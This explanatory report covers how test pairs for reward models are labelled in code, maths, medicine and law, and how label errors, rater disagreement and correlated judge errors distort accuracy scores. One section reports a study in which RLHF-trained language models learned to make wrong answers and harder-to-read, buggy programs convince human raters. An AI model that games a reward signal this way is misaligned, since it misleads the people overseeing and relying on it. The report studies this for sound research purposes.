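# Sourcing ground truth for testing reward models in specialist domains

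## How reward models are tested, and why ordinary raters are not enough

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score rating the answer. Developers of language models use these scores in training and to choose among candidate answers, because paying people to read every answer would cost too much. Before relying on a reward model, researchers test it on pairs of answers where they already know which is better. In programming, mathematics, medicine and law, this is hard to know because a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one to most readers. Ground truth is the evidence researchers use to decide which answer is better, though it can be wrong.

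### Scores, pairs and accuracy

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and developers train a reward model to predict those picks. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

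The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the final layers swapped for one that outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the standard formula for training it, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

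With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is about 73%. For each pair in the training data, the network's penalty is log(1 + e^(r − c)), where c is the score of the answer that people chose and r is the score of the one they rejected. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The network learns to predict the comparisons it receives, whether or not people chose the correct answer.

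Developers can also use a reward model without further training, in best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers to one question, say sixteen, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This helps as long as the score tracks quality, but if one wrong answer scores above fifteen sound ones, the user gets the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning carries the same risk over thousands of updates, so Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

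Reward models are usually tested on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a better one (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). The model scores each response separately and ranks the pair correctly if the chosen response gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and random guessing gives 50%. Suppose a test has four pairs, and the scores for chosen and rejected are 3.1 and 1.4 on a sorting function, 0.2 and −0.5 on an integral, 1.9 and 2.3 on a drug dose, and −1.0 and −1.8 on a tenancy question. The model ranks three of the four correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. The narrow margin on the integral counts as much as the wide one on the sorting function. Some reward models write a verdict in words instead of giving a number, and their accuracy is calculated the same way if the verdict names a winner.

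RewardBench, a test built by Lambert and colleagues, includes 164 pairs of correct and buggy code in each of six programming languages and 447 pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions. They wanted each label to have a verifiable reason, so that a good reward model should get every pair right. Older test sets record only what raters preferred, and the raters disagreed so often that the highest achievable accuracy on some of these sets is between 60 and 70%. In the 2024 results, the best open model scored 97.3% on the code and mathematics pairs, while none of the top twenty scored above 75.3% on a mixture of older sets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) concluded in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench was no longer useful for the strongest reward models, which scored above 95%, partly because formatting gave away some of the answers.

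### What a label can record

The label "chosen" on a test pair may mean that people preferred the response, that it is correct, or that a professional would accept it. On easy questions, the same response usually meets all three criteria.

Ordinary raters may not prefer the correct answer to a legal question. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 288 lay people. Participants could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's, but still favoured the language model's. Their labels would be good evidence of what lay people like, but not of which advice states the law correctly.

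An answer can also be correct but unacceptable to a professional. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen licensed physicians assessed answers from four chatbots and could tag an answer as unsafe if any part of it might harm a patient who acted on it. An accurate list of the causes of chest pain could be unsafe by that standard if it left out when to call an ambulance. Each label is the judgment of the one physician who assessed that question.

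*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) separates these meanings. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers from three language models to thirty patient questions from a public forum. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm and whether the answer conveyed the right urgency. The lay people scored how easy the answer was to understand and act on and how much they trusted it. Tests built from these two sets of ratings would measure different things, even with identical prompts and responses.

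Many labels combine several criteria into one judgment. Wang and colleagues required the people who compared code for their dataset to have software engineering experience, and asked them to consider, besides the general guidelines, whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. If a reward model's scores conflict with one of these labels, the model may have failed to detect a bug, or it may just give comments a different weight.

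### How non-specialists fare on hard material

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives the common explanation that crowdsourcing fails on specialist questions because raters from the general public lack the structured knowledge the evaluation requires. This argument needs measurements to support it.

In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated medical answers from either doctors on an online health platform or a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. According to the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), the average trust rating was 4.26 for the accurate machine answers, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. The difference between the inaccurate answers and the doctors' could be due to chance. Anyone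 who used these ratings to label test pairs, each with a doctor's answer and an inaccurate machine answer, would get labels little better than random. Participants also reported a strong tendency to follow the harmful advice. The study measured trust and perceived validity, a less strict test than picking the correct answer, and it used a language model that is now several generations old.

A very small sample of ordinary use shows the same weakness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined fifty responses from people's conversations with language models. Twelve made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In one conversation, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the language model until it made something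 up.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on the question, separates three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater under time pressure calls it correct, and what score it gets from a reward model that imitates human raters. A test whose labels come from raters compares only the last two, so a reward model that reproduced every mistake the raters made would get a perfect score.

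Wen and colleagues gave raters two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge whether a language model had correctly answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They saw the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgments. They judged outputs from each language model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

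| Task and reward signal | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests as reward | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than chance. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, but this didn't help because incorrect programs now often passed every test they wrote. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the raters had to rely more on those tests.

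The rise in these figures is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the story. The language model saw so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. Under those conditions, it could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer language model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared. They re-ran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the setup had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not re-run that training. They still think the underlying risk is plausible.

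The error rates from before RLHF matter more for sourcing labels, and they do not depend on how RLHF changed the language models. On the reading task, careful raters with a financial incentive to be right misjudged about two in five answers, when guessing would have misjudged one in two. Students who knew Python accepted three in ten of the wrong programs. Both groups were judging the output of small language models from 2023, whose errors are probably easier to spot than those of current models.

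*Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset in which ordinary crowdworkers and screened domain experts labelled preferences separately. Switching from one pool to the other changed about half of the item-level decisions. Yet the ranking of language models was identical under both sets of labels, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on each of the two datasets in the analysis. A ranking of a few models can stay the same even when many individual labels change. Pairwise accuracy is more sensitive to such changes because it depends on the label of every pair. The comparison shows that the choice of pool has a large effect on item-level decisions, but it does not establish that the experts were right where the pools differed.

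Replacing human raters with a strong language model is cheaper but does not solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* reports that an uncalibrated frontier model agreed with the expert consensus far less than a system calibrated to experts did, and that rewriting the model's instructions did not close the gap. Also, if one language model supplies the labels, a reward model's accuracy measures how well it agrees with that language model, including any favouritism in the labels. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, a popular labeller for earlier datasets, tends to prefer its own answers.

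Specialists are the obvious remedy, but their expertise has to match the subject closely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where they and a language model had judged an answer's relevance differently. Those working near their field deferred to the model significantly more often than those working squarely within it, who tended to call the difference a matter of opinion, though the samples were small. Even well-matched experts miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in machine-made ratings of teaching videos. Experts who checked the ratings caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ratings. Experts also disagree with one another, often reasonably, which is why *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) advises against treating their ratings as ground truth.

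### Four sources of ground truth

Some of this trouble goes away if a label does not need a person's opinion. A computer can run code against tests (an execution check) or compare a final answer with a stored one (the answer key). A test builder can also deliberately put a mistake into a good response (an injected error), so that the worse response is known from the start. Where none of these methods will work, qualified people have to judge, either by comparing two responses directly or by marking each against a written list of criteria (a rubric). The 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) did both on the same legal work.

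Each source of ground truth misses some errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the faulty programs that students accepted had passed every test the students thought of. In the reading task, the answer key showed which option was right but not whether the argument for it contained invented evidence.

| Source | What it certifies | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Execution check | The code gave the expected results on the tests | Inputs that no test covers; readability; whether the tests match the request |
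| Answer key | The final answer matches the stored one | The reasoning and explanation; whether the key is right |
| Expert judgment | A qualified person preferred or accepted the response | Errors that this person missed; whether another expert would agree |
| Injected error | The rejected response contains a known mistake | Other mistakes in either response; whether models make such mistakes unprompted; surface traces of the edit |

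## What wrong labels and disagreement do to a score

Whatever the source of the labels, some test pairs have the worse response marked as chosen. The share of such pairs, called the label error rate, limits the score a good reward model can reach and makes models look more alike than they are. The size of both effects can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### From label errors to measured accuracy

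Let a be the reward model's true accuracy and e the label error rate. The model gets credit for a pair if its ranking and the label are both right, or if both are wrong. If label errors fall independently of the model's mistakes, these two cases have probabilities a(1 − e) and (1 − a)e, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Suppose a model with 90% true accuracy is tested on 1,000 pairs, 10% of which have wrong labels. It ranks 900 pairs correctly, but 90 of those are mislabelled and are marked wrong. Of its 100 mistakes, 10 are on mislabelled pairs and are marked right. Its score is therefore 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. A perfect model would score 90%, because it would be marked wrong on every mislabelled pair. Random guessing would score 50% on average, whatever the share of wrong labels.

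Wrong labels multiply the difference between two models' accuracies by 1 − 2e, where e is the label error rate. A 10% error rate shrinks the difference by a fifth, so models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%.

| Label error rate | Perfect model scores | 90% model scores | 80% model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 88.4% | 78.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
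| 20% | 80% | 74% | 68% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general formula for language models that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. It has separate error rates for right answers that the judge rejects and wrong answers that it accepts, and it reduces to the formula above when the two are equal. They also run it backwards, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

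a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

If measured accuracy is 82% and the label error rate e is 10%, the corrected accuracy is 90%. Wrongly assuming that e is 5% would give 85.6%, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate of e.

Label error rates of a few per cent are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets. The older preference sets mentioned above, with ceilings of 60 to 70%, are much worse. If wrong labels alone caused those ceilings, measured differences between models would be only 20 to 40% of their true size.

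### Estimating the error rate from agreement

The direct way to estimate e is to have trusted experts recheck a random sample of labels. Many test builders have only the agreement between two raters. If each rater errs independently on a share e of the pairs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Solving for the error rate e gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2, so 80% agreement implies that each rater is wrong on about 11% of pairs. A majority vote of three such raters is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3.5%.

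| Agreement between two raters | Error rate of each | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 18.7% |

To get a majority label from three readers, the third needs to read only the pairs on which the first two disagree. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, assigned two physicians to most questions and called in another only when the two produced no majority. With two possible labels and 80% agreement, this takes 2.2 readings per pair on average and gives the same labels as having all three read every pair.

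The error rates in the table are too low if raters share mistakes, as two doctors would if both had learned the same outdated dose. Two raters disagree on a pair only when one is right and the other is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of pairs, their error rates must average at least 10%. Pairs that both get wrong raise that average, but the agreement figure doesn't show how many there are.

Agreement rates also depend on how and when a study measures them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a language model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports for each task. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The later figure cannot go into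 the formula because the annotators had by then heard one another's reasons.

### Kappa and the prevalence problem

Two raters who flip coins agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. If the raters also make errors independently and at the same rate e, kappa equals (1 − 2e)². One rater's errors then shrink the differences between reward models' scores to the square root of kappa, here 0.77, times their true size.

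The same 80% agreement can give a lower kappa when one label is more common. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort marking criteria into factual, procedural and normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but most criteria were normative, so chance agreement was 65% and kappa was only 0.43.

Kappa falls sharply when nearly all the labels are the same, even if raters usually agree. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physicians' marking criteria, for use in Japan. Two physicians reviewed each adapted criterion and gave the same verdict 93.7% of the time. Of their 2,046 verdicts, 1,978 were "no issue". Raters who gave "no issue" that often at random would agree about 93.5% of the time, so kappa works out at roughly 0.03. The physicians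 also judged whether a language model's response met each criterion. Those labels were balanced, with 48% "met", and kappa was 0.51 even though the physicians agreed only 75.6% of the time.

Hisada and colleagues take the 93.7% as a sign that the criteria were good, not as a measure of the reviewers' reliability. That seems right. The two physicians raised 68 objections across about 65 criteria, so they hardly ever objected to the same one, and a criterion that both approved could still have a fault.

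Some researchers replace or supplement kappa in such cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports PABAK alongside a kappa of 0.067 for experts who agreed 92.6% of the time. With two labels, PABAK is calculated by doubling the observed agreement and subtracting one, which is equivalent to kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%. PABAK would be 0.87 for the Japanese criteria, but that figure doesn't show that the reviewers objected to different criteria.

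Builders of test pairs can avoid the problem by shuffling the order of the two responses before anyone labels them. The problem returns when experts check finished labels and approve nearly all of them. In that case, the useful figure is how many of their objections the experts share.

### When the reward model shares the labeller's mistakes

So far the label errors have been independent of the reward model's mistakes. A test pair has only one wrong ranking, so a model that gets a mislabelled pair wrong always matches the label. If c is the share of pairs that the model and the labeller both get wrong, then

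measured accuracy = a − e + 2c.

With a 10% label error rate, the 90% model scores 82% if its errors are independent of the labeller's (c = 1%), 80% if the errors never overlap, and 100% if they overlap completely. If the model shares half of the labeller's mistakes, it scores 90%, the same as a perfect model. A score above 1 − e is therefore suspicious. *TamilEOT* (2026), which concerns software that detects when someone on the phone has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with labelling errors.

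Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that supplied the answers, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones.

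*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlap on pairs from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the benchmark's label on 91 to 93% of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose one such model supplies the labels and another is tested against them as a reward model, each with an 8% error rate. If their errors were independent, the score would be 85%. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, and the score is 93.5%, higher than the 92% a perfect reward model would get.

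Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. If three judges with 8% error rates were independent, their majority would be right 98% of the time, but the majority of these three was right 93.3% of the time. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between errors. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. That figure measures how much information the votes carry, so it does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

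These results weaken a common defence of machine labels. *DeepResearch RewardBench* takes its labels from scores given by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and acknowledges that testing other language models on those labels could be circular. It responds in part that only one of the 19 models it tests helped produce them. But a model that produced no labels can still make the same mistakes as the labellers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge. Hossain and colleagues found a low correlation, 0.07, between frontier models and small open ones, but the small models were right on only about two-thirds of pairs.

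Independent errors shrink a difference between two models without reversing it, but errors that favour one model can reverse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. They could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points. Fiedler graded single answers rather than pairs, but the same problem applies to reward models. The correction formula is safe only if someone has checked, for each reward model, how often it matches labels that are wrong.

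### Keeping only the pairs on which two labels agree

Test builders often have a machine and a person each label every pair, and discard the pairs where the two labels differ. Suppose each label is wrong 10% of the time, independently. Out of 1,000 pairs, both labels are right on 810, both are wrong on 10, and they differ on 180. The builder keeps 820 pairs, of which 1.2% have the wrong label.

That is a large improvement, but shared mistakes undo much of it. If the person's and the machine's errors were as correlated as those of the three frontier judges, both would be wrong on about 60 pairs. The builder would keep 921 pairs, 6.6% of them mislabelled. High agreement between the two sources can therefore be a sign of shared errors.

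Filtering also removes hard pairs, since those are where labels differ most. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench split mainly on borderline responses. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs are easy, with each label wrong 2% of the time, and half are hard, with each label wrong 25% of the time. The filter keeps 480 easy pairs but only about 312 hard ones, and a tenth of those hard pairs still have the wrong label. A reward model that is right on 98% of easy pairs and 75% of hard ones has a true accuracy of 86.5% on the full set and 88.9% on the filtered one, so filtering makes the same model look better.

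*TamilEOT* reports real data in which two labelling sources agreed on 62.3% of the test clips. On those clips, 99.3% of labels were right, compared with 93.5% on the disputed clips. Dropping the disputed clips would cut the error rate from 2.9% to 0.7%, but it would also remove more than a third of the test, most of it correctly labelled. The figures are based on one listener's check of 197 clips, and three of that listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

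*DeepResearch RewardBench* instead excludes pairs of reports whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, to keep the test difficult. However, a scoring error is most likely to put two reports in the wrong order when their scores are close. Sending disputed pairs to another expert keeps the hard material without accepting doubtful labels, but it costs more.

### Sampling error in 150 and 1,300 pairs

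A test is also a sample of the pairs its builder might have written. If a model scores p on n independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 82%, the 95% confidence interval is 76 to 88% on 150 pairs and 80 to 84% on 1,300. Adding pairs narrows the interval around 82% rather than around the true accuracy of 90%, because label errors do not average out.

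Correcting for label errors also widens the interval. If e is known to be exactly 10%, a corrected accuracy of 90% has a margin of plus or minus 7.7 points on 150 pairs and 2.6 points on 1,300. The 1,300 pairs are then about as informative as 510 with perfect labels. In practice e is also an estimate, and if it comes from rechecking 200 labels and finding 20 wrong, the margins grow to about 8.7 and 4.9 points. On the larger test, most of the uncertainty then comes from having rechecked only 200 labels.

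Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because pairs that both models rank alike cancel out. Suppose only model A matches the label on 10% of pairs and only model B does on another 6%, so A leads by 4 points. With 150 pairs, the 95% interval for that lead runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points, so B might be the better model. With 1,300 pairs, it runs from 1.8 to 6.2 points.

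The calculations above count each pair as one observation, however many judges voted on it. Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when analysts count every vote separately. They drew samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench 2 and had ten judges vote on each pair. In 28% of the samples, counting votes gave a statistically significant result and counting pairs did not. On mathematics pairs, this happened at most 2% of the time. Pairs built from the same prompt call for similar caution because they tend to succeed or fail together. Hisada and colleagues deal with a similar problem by bootstrapping whole cases. They resample conversations at random, keeping all the criteria for each conversation together, recompute the score 2,000 times and take the interval from the spread.

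## Code labelled by running it

An execution check tests a program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. It takes little compute, and anyone with the same tests can repeat it. But people or language models have to write the tests, and poor tests mislabel code by passing faulty programs and failing correct ones.

### From a programming task to a test pair

A test builder starts with a task that has a written description and a set of tests, and then works through four steps:

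1. Run a reference solution, if there is one, and drop the task if that solution fails.
2. Sample several programs for the task from one or more language models.
3. Run every program on every test, in an isolated environment and with a time limit.
4. Take a program that passed every test as the chosen response, and one that failed at least one test as the rejected response.

Some tasks yield no pair. If each sampled program passes with probability p, a batch of N programs contains at least one pass and one failure with probability

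1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

If each of eight sampled programs independently has probability p of passing the tests, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure to pair is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 90%, and 8% when p is 99%. Very easy and very hard tasks therefore mostly drop out, and the remaining pairs come mainly from tasks that the sampled language models solve only some of the time.

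The failing program determines how hard a pair is to judge, since one that crashes immediately is easy to mark down. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) evaluated reward models on rejected programs that passed most but not all of their tests, and most of the models could not distinguish degrees of partial correctness. That set has only 37 pairs, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 16 points either way.

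### Wrong programs that pass

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and a language model writes this function:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function returns the correct median for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, the median is the average of the two middle entries, so [1, 2, 3, 4] should give 2.5, but the function returns 3. If the only tests are [3, 1, 2], [5] and [9, 7, 8, 1, 2], the function passes them all and the builder labels it correct.

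That mistake alone does not put a pair the wrong way round. As long as correct programs never fail, any program that fails is wrong, and the builder ends up with a pair of two wrong programs. For a reversal, a correct program must also fail. Suppose the second sample is:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

This version handles both odd and even lengths, but division in Python produces a decimal, so it returns 2.0 on the first test. If the checking software compares printed text, "2.0" does not match "2" and this version fails the test. The builder then marks the faulty function as chosen and the correct one as rejected.

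To calculate how often each outcome occurs, suppose that 10% of wrong programs pass and 10% of correct programs fail, and that the builder draws one passing program and one failing program at random.

| Pair | If half of all samples are correct | If a fifth are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen correct, rejected wrong | 81% | 67% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 30% |
| Both correct | 9% | 2% |
| Chosen wrong, rejected correct | 1% | 1% |

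Few pairs are reversed, so the label error rate is only 1%. But when both programs in a pair are correct or both are wrong, correctness gives no reason to prefer either. A reward model that judged correctness perfectly and guessed on those pairs would score 90% in the first case and 83% in the second. Weak tests do more damage on hard tasks because most samples are wrong, and the few wrong ones that pass make up a large share of all passes.

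Errors cluster in tasks with bad tests rather than spreading evenly over tasks, as the table assumes, so it matters how common such tasks are. The EvalPlus project drew attention to weak tests in 2023. It added many automatically generated tests to HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, and some programs that had passed the original tests then failed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audits SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from the history of real software projects. In each task, a language model has to write a change that passes new tests without breaking what already works. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests had low coverage, so an incomplete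 solution could pass. AI agents also inspected the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final call, and this review found low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark.

Both percentages count tasks on which wrong code could pass, not wrong programs that did pass. They may be too low, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The engineers and the agents differed most on low coverage, which is probably the hardest fault to spot because the reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass the tests.

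Having language models write more tests helps only if those tests are right. Paul and colleagues warn that many automatic methods rely on circular consensus, in which models write both the programs and the tests, and the majority result counts as correct. If most of the sampled programs mishandled lists of even length and returned 3 as the median of [1, 2, 3, 4], the test would require 3, and the correct function, which returns 2.5, would fail. Builders also tend to choose well-formed inputs, so the tests may never include an empty list.

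### Correct programs that fail

The best evidence on this error comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the code change that resolved it. A language model's solution must pass the tests that came with that change, which are hidden from the model, and older tests for the rest of the software. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem in 2024 to remove those with unfair tests.

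OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, found that many unfair tests remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 59.4% of the problems, the tests or the description had a serious flaw. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour missing from the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

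One problem was to make an existing tool that draws diagrams of Python code take type hints into account. The original developer had added a function named get_annotation, and the tests imported it by name, so a working solution that used another name failed before any test of its behaviour could run. Another problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so language models often fixed the fault described and still failed.

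OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are likely to be overrepresented among them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. The selection also tends to miss problems whose tests are too lax, because models usually pass them.

The engineers judged 34.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken and the agents 27.4%, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The main faults were low test coverage, overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but has withdrawn that advice.

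Yet the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have written an incomplete solution that the tests failed to catch, guessed an unstated requirement, or reproduced the original code from memory. OpenAI found signs of memorisation in the earlier benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter not specified in the description, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. A test pair built from such a problem could have a memorised solution as the chosen response and an equally correct solution that was not memorised as the rejected response.

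These rates come from tests that developers wrote to check one specific change. Programming contests define inputs and outputs more precisely, so overly strict tests are probably less common there. A program that fails because it lacks a function the task never named may still be correct, and a builder who reads the error messages can leave it out of the dataset.

A test can fail because of the operating system or the version of Python, even when the code is correct. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which rates the benchmark "Flawed", reports that Epoch runs only the 484 problems it has validated on its own machines.

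### Themis-CodeRewardBench

Paul and colleagues built a larger test of reward models for code because existing tests rely on a few simple, older problem sets. One of these sets, which also supplies RewardBench's code pairs, has become so easy that it no longer separates good reward models from each other. The new benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair concerns one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability (including ease of maintenance) or security.

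The largest set of correctness pairs, about 2,400, consists of programs that people submitted to programming contests. Others contain bugs that people inserted by hand into working solutions. Many speed labels come from running two programs and comparing them. Some readability and security labels come from CodeQL, a static analyser that searches source code for known faults without running it. About two in five pairs come from commits, the recorded changes to a software project, that Paul and colleagues collected from the code-hosting site GitHub. In these pairs, the older version of the code is the rejected response and the newer version is the chosen one.

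They tested more than fifty reward models, including six of their own, called Themis-RM. The table gives the approximate number of pairs for each criterion, the share from the newly collected commits, and pairwise accuracy.

| Criterion | Pairs | From new commits | Best other model | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4,800 | 17% | 88.8% | 94.3% |
| Speed | 1,300 | 18% | 67.1% | 85.0% |
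| Memory use | 290 | 87% | 77.2% | 95.2% |
| Readability | 1,500 | 91% | 75.5% | 87.6% |
| Security | 990 | 78% | 78.3% | 94.6% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for criteria other than correctness and often no better than chance. This is true of many models, but Athene-RM-70B was the best other model on the last four criteria and scored well above 50% on each. Even on correctness, most models did much worse on code from commits than on contest problems.

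Some reward models that write their scores as text did worse than guessing, with one at 27.9% overall. Paul and colleagues attribute this partly to how coarse these scores are. A model that gives both programs four out of five has not ranked the chosen one higher, and such ties probably explain the results below 50%.

Themis-RM's large lead calls for some caution because its training data included commits collected by the same procedure as the test's, though from other projects and an earlier period. If that procedure makes systematic mistakes, a model trained on its output could learn to reproduce them and score higher as a result. This cannot explain the lead on speed, where few pairs come from commits, but the training data for speed drew on some of the same contest collections as the test.

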